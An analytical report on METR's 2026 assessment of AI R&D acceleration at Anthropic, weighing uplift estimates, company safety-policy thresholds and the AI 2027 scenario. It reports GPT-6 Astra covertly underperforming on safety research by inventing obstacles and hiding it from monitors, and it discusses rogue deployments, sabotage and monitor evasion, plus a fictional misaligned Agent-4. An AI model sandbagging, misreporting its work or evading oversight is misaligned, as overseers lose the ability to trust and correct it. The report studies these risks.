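METR studied Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which companies meter AI use. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

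Some of the benchmark scores were for models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to try these models itself. Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, whose results a program or another AI can grade, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as writing that Anthropic had made as much progress on these benchmarks in one year as in the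 previous two.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it by October 2026, and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8.

The 80% figure is the least well supported part of the assessment. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR had no decisive evidence for it. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

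AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" there. Most of AI's effect therefore came from helping people. If METR is right, AI can double the pace of capability research well before it can replace researchers.

### How firm the doubling is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also varied its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and the estimate then ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

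When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Their older models would then look better than they were, and including them would hide some real acceleration. The public data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

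It also matters whether Anthropic's progress sped up permanently or jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a return to the old rate. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to believe and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

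A combination of a jump and faster growth is still possible. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the data quite well. The new trend in METR's graph is about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15. A jump of four points followed by the 1.63-fold rate would also add 29 points in the first year, but only 25 in the second. A few more months of scores should help distinguish these possibilities.

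METR's conclusion also rested on evidence it could not publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

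Outsiders can compare Anthropic's public and private accounts in one case. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also said a factor above two was plausible. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR told readers that the public version understated the acceleration.

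METR judged in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic declared its acceleration threshold met, though it based this on models it expected to build.

Some acceleration therefore seems well established. The published benchmark data alone support a factor of 1.4 about as well as a factor of 2, and the case for 2 depends on how much one trusts METR's interpretation of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

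### From twice the pace to ten times the work

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubled pace implies a far larger uplift for each researcher, perhaps tenfold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

She begins with the two parts of effective compute. Training compute has not grown faster than before, so better algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. If algorithms used to supply a share s of progress, and progress as a whole is now a times as fast, then algorithmic progress must be

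1 + (a − 1)/s

times as fast as before. With a = 2, this is 3 if algorithms used to supply half of progress, and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra gives the same range, 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 because she is unsure how large the acceleration is and how much of it AI caused.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.5 × compute^0.5. If experiment compute stays on its old path, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. A 2- to 3-fold speed-up therefore requires a 4- to 9-fold uplift in labour.

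Finally, Cotra assumes that ideas get harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute made up for this and kept progress steady. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human staff still grows at roughly the old rate. AI's uplift must therefore keep rising to keep progress at double its earlier pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the uplift needs to be about 10, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

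Like Greenblatt's 10x AI, this means people working ten times faster. That is worth much more than ten times the staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done in an hour as one person. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

The size of the uplift matters for the danger threshold as well as the useful one. METR placed one of its precursors to an AI takeover at about a tenfold uplift, and Greenblatt estimated that such AI at a careless company poses a risk of about 5%. If Cotra is right, Anthropic is roughly at that level now, with AI whose time horizon is about a working week.

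Cotra's estimate is much higher than the 2.6 that the formula Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt gives for an acceleration of 1.7. Her approach suits METR's figure better because METR measured capabilities, which also grow as training runs get larger, while the formula describes only the pace of research. The table compares the two approaches for several values of the acceleration due to AI. The last column is based on the assumption that algorithms used to supply half of progress, and it leaves out Cotra's adjustment for ideas becoming harder to find.

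| Acceleration due to AI | Uplift by Kwa's formula | Uplift by Cotra's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.7 | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 25 |

Cotra squares the speed-up, so small errors in the acceleration become large errors in the uplift. METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of 1.3 or 3, which her method converts to uplifts of 2.6 and 25. The estimated acceleration of 1.4 for all developers gives an uplift of about 3, even if AI caused all of that acceleration.

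The required uplift also depends on the form of the equation. In Greenblatt's 2024 formula, a shortage of computing power removes a fixed share of the gain from extra labour. If that share is a quarter, doubling the pace requires an uplift of only about 4.3.

Experiment compute is another weak point. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but its published findings do not rule out a larger supply of experiment compute. In Cotra's equation, if experiment compute were double what the old trend would have provided, the uplift needed would fall from 9 to 4.5. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also says experiment compute and hiring could explain some of the faster progress.

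Davidson, who studies the possibility of an intelligence explosion, thinks the doubling counts against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. It doesn't test the milder view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

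### What the code counts imply

Kwa bases his estimate on what researchers produce instead of how fast the models improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the figure he relies on, that the average engineer ships eight times as much code as in 2021–2025, though Kwa gives the baseline as 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times.

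That is a quarter of Cotra's figure. Kwa left out any help with reading, planning or interpreting results. In his simplest model, AI help with code alone gives 2.8. To reach 10, AI would also have to speed up everything else about twelvefold, which is hard to believe. To reach 5.8, the figure in the table for an acceleration of 1.7, it would have to speed up everything else about fourfold.

Kwa's data stop in June, however, and later figures are much higher. Infobae (2026), in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, reports from the company's securities filing that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Kwa's simplest model converts this to an uplift of about 6.7 from coding alone. A rise from 8 to 45 in one quarter would depart so sharply from the earlier trend that the two figures may well count different people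 or different code. Still, with the newer figure, Kwa's method gives a result much closer to Cotra's.

The amount of code written is a poor measure of research, and probably a worse one as code becomes easier to produce. To adjust for AI's longer code, Kwa used data from a METR trial in which programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. The same adjustment would cut the newer figure from 6.7 to about 5. He also says people at METR now generate a lot of code they would never have bothered to write by hand. A colleague of his accepts that a twofold uplift is plausible but objects that Kwa changed his mind too much because of a single metric.

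### Why self-reports mislead

Cotra found some support for her estimate in informal Slack polls, where Anthropic's staff reported that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR gave the polls little weight because people had voted by emoji reaction, without much thought.

METR has had reason to distrust such answers since early 2025, when it ran a trial with experienced open-source programmers. It randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for, and timed how long each task took. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%.

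The AI of early 2025 was far weaker, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. The gap between belief and measurement is more relevant, but it isn't enough by itself to dismiss the Slack polls, because an error of the same proportion would reduce 12 to about 8. A bigger problem is that people who feel faster may be doing more work of little value. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI tools, while median estimates of how much the tools multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2. METR doubted even the lower figures.

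Companies can make such surveys less reliable by designing or scoring them poorly. In February, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. In its review, METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

Sceptics have made mistakes in the other direction. When Anthropic appeared to say in April that its staff were four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called an uplift that large very unlikely. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. If the METR team's estimate of a doubling is roughly right, sceptics discounted the companies' statements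 too heavily.

### Who leads the research

A company could also measure how much of its research AI leads, instead of how much faster people work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so its accuracy depends on how well they judge who led each piece of work.

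Even taken at face value, 26% would raise each person's output by a factor of only about 1.35 if AI gave no help with the remaining 74%, by the same arithmetic as Leike's 99% target. For a tenfold uplift, people would have to do that 74% more than seven times as fast. The rise since February may matter more than the level. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027.

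Leading research requires deciding which experiments are worth running, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how well AI models do this. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks and compared them with the best attempt on each task from 24 recruited human experts. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments each time. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

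This affects Cotra's calculation because it is a way around the shortage of experiment compute. In her equation, getting 2.3 times as much out of the same compute would speed up algorithmic progress by about 1.5 times with no increase in labour. If algorithmic progress is three times as fast as before, extra labour would then have to explain only a factor of two, so researchers would need to work about four times as fast instead of nine times. Anthropic would see this gain only if its staff let Claude choose experiments and if the results carried over to much larger projects.

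They may not carry over fully, because AI did poorly at designing new tests for METR. Newsroom America explains that companies have trouble using reinforcement learning for work whose success is hard to define or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. An AI may be very good at finding the most informative next experiment on a given problem but poor at deciding which problem deserves a year of work. This fits METR's finding that people at Anthropic still lead the most important parts of model training.

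### Help that safety research does not get

METR's doubling concerns capabilities and does not measure how much faster safety research has become. METR also lost one chance to learn more. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic agreed to a check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, then dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

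OpenAI has direct evidence that one model can be less useful for safety research than for other work of the same difficulty. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research, and about 10% when it was presented as safety research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

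Carlsmith's condition for useful AI depends on people being able to draw out the AI's ability. On safety work, people could draw out only about five-eighths of the ability that GPT-6 Astra showed on capabilities work, so a company that judged the model by its capabilities work would have overestimated its help with safety by about 60%. The problem doesn't necessarily shrink as models improve, since the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

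OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Many of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing these would arguably have been right. The gap could therefore be smaller for safety research that looks harmless, such as fixing a model's tendency to flatter users. But testing a monitor requires building something that tries to evade it, so some of the most important safety work will always look suspicious. The gap also grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not found the exact cause.

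## Thresholds in company safety policies and outside reviews of them

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This matters for safety as well as for research, because Anthropic had already named such a doubling as a sign of danger in its safety policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies. Each company lists the capabilities that would call for stronger precautions, so the policies are in effect published estimates of where danger begins.

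### The current wording

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated R&D. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from April 2025, has two levels of danger, High and Critical. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. The table summarises how each policy defines dangerous progress in AI R&D.

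| Threshold | Speed of AI progress | Ability to do researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Twice as fast as without significant help from AI, plausibly in large part because of AI | Could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost |
| OpenAI, High | No condition | As much help as giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 |
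| OpenAI, Critical | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | A superhuman research scientist |
| Google, acceleration level | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" through the use of AI | No condition |
| Google, automation level | No condition | Could do the work of any team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost |

Where a row has two conditions, meeting either one is enough to reach the threshold. By the formula Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt, Anthropic's doubling requires an uplift of about 3.5, while OpenAI's fivefold speed-up requires about 19. Cotra's method gives uplifts of 9 and 81, respectively. These formulas are unreliable for such large speed-ups, but OpenAI's Critical level clearly requires a much larger speed-up than Anthropic's threshold does.

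The difference in cost matters less, because if AI costs fall as fast as Genewein and colleagues estimate, AI that costs five times as much as researchers would cost the same as them in just over a year.

Google's acceleration level has no numerical threshold, so two people could look at the same data and disagree about whether a model had reached it. It also applies only to AI that has already sped up development, whereas Anthropic can act on what it expects to happen. OpenAI combines an early sign, a superhuman scientist, with a late one, a shorter time between model generations.

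OpenAI's early sign is hard to apply. *TasteVal* found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best of 24 human experts, so AI may already be superhuman at one part of a research scientist's job. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that if OpenAI means something different in kind from such narrow successes, it needs to say what. OpenAI's High level is also hard to apply to the company's research intern, which does a lot of work but needs people to step in far more often than a mid-career engineer would.

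### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' progress in one year. If computation and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold, and the doubled rate is 9², or 81-fold, a year. Anthropic warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity.

To cross the threshold, the new pace must be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has kept up without such help over at least three generations of models. For example, a company that would expect 12 points a year on some index, but once kept up 15 points a year for three generations, would have to reach 30 points a year rather than 24.

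METR's central estimate for Anthropic's own index is 1.9 times the earlier pace, just below the threshold of double, but the interval around the estimate extends well above and below that threshold. The public benchmark data therefore aren't enough to tell whether Anthropic has crossed it.

The choice of baseline could matter as much as the measurement error. Zinner reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the company's 2025 speed-up, but considered AI to have since become a key factor in sustaining the faster trends. If Anthropic kept up the faster pace for three generations without significant help from AI, that pace becomes the baseline and is harder to double.

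Anthropic's July revision also specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI only makes up for a slowdown. Suppose researchers run out of easy ideas, so that progress without AI would fall to half its old speed, but AI doubles it again. Research would be twice as fast as it would be without AI, but overall progress would be no faster than before, and continuing that trend would give no particular reason to expect further acceleration.

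The danger threshold is slightly separate from the useful one, because AI could help enormously with research and still stay below Anthropic's threshold as long as other factors were slowing progress. Anthropic says it wants to identify "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace, but admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

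### From a junior researcher to the whole staff

Anthropic first added an AI R&D threshold in October 2024. It split this into two levels in March 2025 and kept both in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025. At the lower level, AI could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. At the higher level, AI could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so doubling that pace would mean growth of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, in one year.

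When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it removed the entry-level threshold, which a single AI able to do a junior researcher's job would have met. The new threshold is met only if AI can replace the entire research staff or progress doubles. It looks like Anthropic now thinks AI must be much more capable before it becomes dangerous.

However, Anthropic had associated the entry-level threshold mainly with AI sabotaging work inside the company, and the new policy has a separate threshold for sabotage. It applies to AI that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive systems and a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and conceal its actions. Such AI is past the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that would irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. It might do this by manipulating how the company trains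 the next model or by distorting evidence about that model's safety. An AI could have these abilities without being able to replace most of Anthropic's researchers.

Anthropic has also changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people make them, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to Anthropic's August report, its models may provide significant uplift to people who might make such weapons but do not meet the new threshold.

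Outsiders have reason to be suspicious when a company rewrites a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic says it revised the weapons threshold to more closely match the danger it is worried about. There is less reason for suspicion about AI R&D than there was in the summer, because Anthropic kept the doubling test and said in November that it had met that test.

### The same ability marks usefulness and danger

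The abilities these policies treat as dangerous are also the ones companies most want. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it classes a superhuman research scientist as Critical, its highest danger category. If OpenAI reaches its goal and improves the system a little further, it may have built something in that category. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from Anthropic's stock-market listing documents that recursive self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

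An AI that automates safety research, such as the automated alignment researcher Leike had in mind, needs most of the skills of an AI that can do capabilities research. If danger begins as soon as AI has those skills, the useful threshold and the danger threshold are nearly the same, with no range between them in which to do the safety work.

The thresholds in company policies are closer to lower limits on the danger threshold than to direct estimates of it. Google sets its critical capability levels at the point where AI may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures", while Carlsmith's danger threshold takes precautions into account. A company uses its policy threshold to decide when to strengthen its precautions, and if those precautions work, the danger threshold rises.

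The danger from AI research is also mostly indirect. Anthropic is concerned that faster progress could make all the other dangers develop very quickly. Google worries that someone could steal a model and use it to build much more powerful ones. Using a security scale from RAND, a US research organisation, it recommends a higher level for models that could automate AI research than for those that could accelerate it. Google expects much of the acceleration to come from whole systems of models built into a company's working methods, so a thief who took one model would not get all the benefit.

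Google's explanation of these two levels mentions catastrophe only for automation, and only if there is no effective defence against attackers with rapidly improving AI. This suggests that Google sees acceleration as an earlier warning. Greenblatt's guesses also imply a lower risk for acceleration than for full automation. The two formulas give an uplift of 3.5 to 9 for a doubling. A straight line on logarithmic axes between his guesses for 3x and 10x AI puts the risk at that uplift at roughly 0.4% to 4% at a careless company. His guess for AI that can only barely automate AI research fully is 25%.

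An AI that is poor at research may still be directly dangerous. Google has a lower threshold for AI that understands where it is running and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the AI significantly undermining human control. Like Anthropic's sabotage threshold, this one doesn't require great skill at research. Useful AI is still more likely to reach Anthropic's sabotage threshold, because people rely on it more and give it more access. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power applies here, because a company can bring a model closer to the sabotage threshold without changing the model, by letting it do more of the company's research.

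### Anthropic's February report

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating R&D in any field. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if Anthropic had chosen those people at random and they had all given the same answer, as many as one in six of its staff might have disagreed.

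METR accepted the conclusion in May but considered the evidence Anthropic presented inadequate, and would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

This kind of evidence can show that Anthropic was right about a model, but it usually comes too late to help the company decide whether to release it. It is also less informative about models a company keeps for its own use, since outsiders can't report on what those models do.

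The doubling since found at Anthropic strengthens METR's objection that large acceleration could come before full automation. An argument that AI can't do the whole job is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic has crossed its R&D threshold.

### Four companies in one assessment

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was broader, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. From 16 February to 16 March, each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving.

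METR divided its evidence into means (what harmful things agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed against the companies' safeguards). From this evidence, it concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not a highly robust one. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

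METR's assessment is closer to an estimate of Carlsmith's danger threshold than the company policies are, because METR considered what agents could do against the precautions actually in place. The two still differ, because Carlsmith leaves out motive and a rogue deployment is a possible step towards taking power rather than a catastrophe in itself. With that caveat, METR's verdict suggests that the most capable AI at these companies was below the danger threshold in early 2026 but might not stay there for long.

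The assessment was also only partly independent. The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, but METR needed their approval to disclose their private information. A company that expected a bad result could have withdrawn without METR telling anyone. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. It stands by those conclusions and thinks future assessments need clearer rules about disclosure.

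### From "very low" to "low"

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, which were too easy to show the upper limit of the model's abilities. On a separate, more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

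Two months later Anthropic published its next risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company also disclosed "Model 2", an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public model and that it did not plan to release. A company can use such a model for its own research, so an estimate of the danger threshold based only on public models may leave out the most important model.

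The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest tests no longer registered improvements in its models, so the company had to rely more on judgement as the models approached the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic effectively conceded some of his objections in the report without changing its conclusions.

METR reviewed two sections of the August report and published its review of the misalignment section in October. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

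In November METR reviewed the section on automated R&D. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold, the company's doubling test. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

These reviews provide some of the best evidence that the range exists. In July 2026, AI was nearly doubling the speed of research at one company, and outsiders with unusual access still thought the risk of catastrophe was low. The AI had reached at least a modest version of the useful threshold without reaching the danger threshold.

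The low risk is less reassuring if it was mainly because the models were not capable enough to do serious harm. A company might hope to strengthen safeguards as its models improve, but each improvement weakens a case based on limited capability, and METR's measurements show capabilities rising quickly. Neither review estimates how much more capable the models would have to become to do serious harm.

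### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic revised its statements about the threshold in the documents for its stock-market listing. On 26 October, it warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after the fact. On 2 November, it amended the documents to say that it had recognised one late in the past and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.

Anthropic declared the threshold met in its filing of 10 November, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models rather than on observations of current ones. It also omitted an earlier statement that no current model exceeded the threshold. Zinner notes that in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two documents are consistent because the assessment covers a single model,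 while the filing covers the direction of the company's research.

Companies have good reason to count expectations, because benchmark scores reflect research already done, and a company that waits for a clear trend may act months too late. But outsiders can't easily check expectations. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts but could not publish them because Anthropic redacted them.

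### What a company does after crossing

The meaning of a threshold also depends on what the company does after reaching it. Anthropic's earlier policy would have required it to stop training past a certain point unless it was certain the AI would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

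Anthropic now plans to keep detailed logs of all critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. Its recommendations for the whole industry go much further and include protection against misuse by a company's own chief executive. They also include very high standards of evidence, because AI might become able to manipulate the evidence about its own safety. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

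Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the R&D threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Such evidence would be hard to find, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can already finish tasks that take people a week. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions.

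Anthropic must also obtain a full outside review whenever it reports on a model past the threshold and redacts so much that readers can't judge the risk. This requirement does not seem to apply to Mythos 5.2, because Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of future models and did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met it. METR's 2026 reviews took place without that requirement.

Google requires an internal review and a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before it releases a model that has passed one of its AI R&D levels or uses it internally in high-risk ways. It does not require either before developing the model further. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the latest version an improvement but criticises it for relying on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

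OpenAI's rule, as written, is stricter. At the High level, OpenAI must reduce the risk sufficiently before release. At the Critical level, it must also do so during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Critical requirement has already applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI classed as Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, according to its *Path to Astra*. For self-improvement, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework never defines which safeguards would suffice at the Critical level. It also notes that OpenAI named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.5, but none for self-improvement.

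## Scenario models: from superhuman coder to superintelligence

Company safety policies list dangerous abilities but not the expected time between them. Scenario models put the abilities in order and give them dates. The best-known models come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that published a story about the near future in April 2025 and a mathematical model that December. In November 2026, its forecasters concluded that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

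### The milestones of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. Eli Lifland, one of its five authors, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted a scenario they believed was realistic, because nobody else had written one.

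The table gives the dates of the story's four main milestones in the ending where OpenBrain races ahead. It also gives the speed-ups assumed in the AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, compared with people working without AI.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Coding for AI research, as well as the best human coder but more quickly and at a low enough cost for many copies | March 2027 | 5 times |
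| Superhuman AI researcher | AI research, as well as the best human researcher, with the same advantages in speed and cost | August 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

By Cotra's formula, if better algorithms normally supply half of AI progress and computing power grows at its usual rate, a superhuman coder would make AI improve about 3 times as fast overall, and a superhuman AI researcher about 13 times as fast.

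The forecasters dated each milestone by guessing how long people would take to reach it from the previous one without AI, then allowing for the speed-up from AI. They guessed 4 years from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, with a 15% chance of no gap, and 19 years from there to superintelligent AI researcher. If the speed-up grows at a steady percentage rate as the work advances, the 4 years shrink to just under five months and the 19 years to about three and a half months.

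The 19-year guess is extremely uncertain, with an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years, which the same arithmetic converts to between two weeks and six years. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of the scenario, notes that by the end AI research runs 2,500 times faster than it would without AI, making a decade of progress every day or so. It also calls it unfortunate that the scenario gives so little detail on the activities that make up AI research. Without that detail, it is hard to tell which abilities each speed-up requires, or which activities would still have to wait for computing power.

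The AI 2027 scenario moves faster than its team expected. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication. Others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

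### Where OpenBrain loses control

In *AI 2027*, the AI built by a fictional company, OpenBrain, is useful long before it is superhuman. In early 2026, OpenBrain already makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. By mid-2027, AI has automated most of the company's research and the speed-up is tenfold. OpenBrain then builds Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher with its own goals.

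The two endings differ in what OpenBrain does when its staff find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. In one, the company keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims instead of people's. In the other, the company shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to weaker models whose reasoning people can read. It then uses those models to help align stronger ones.

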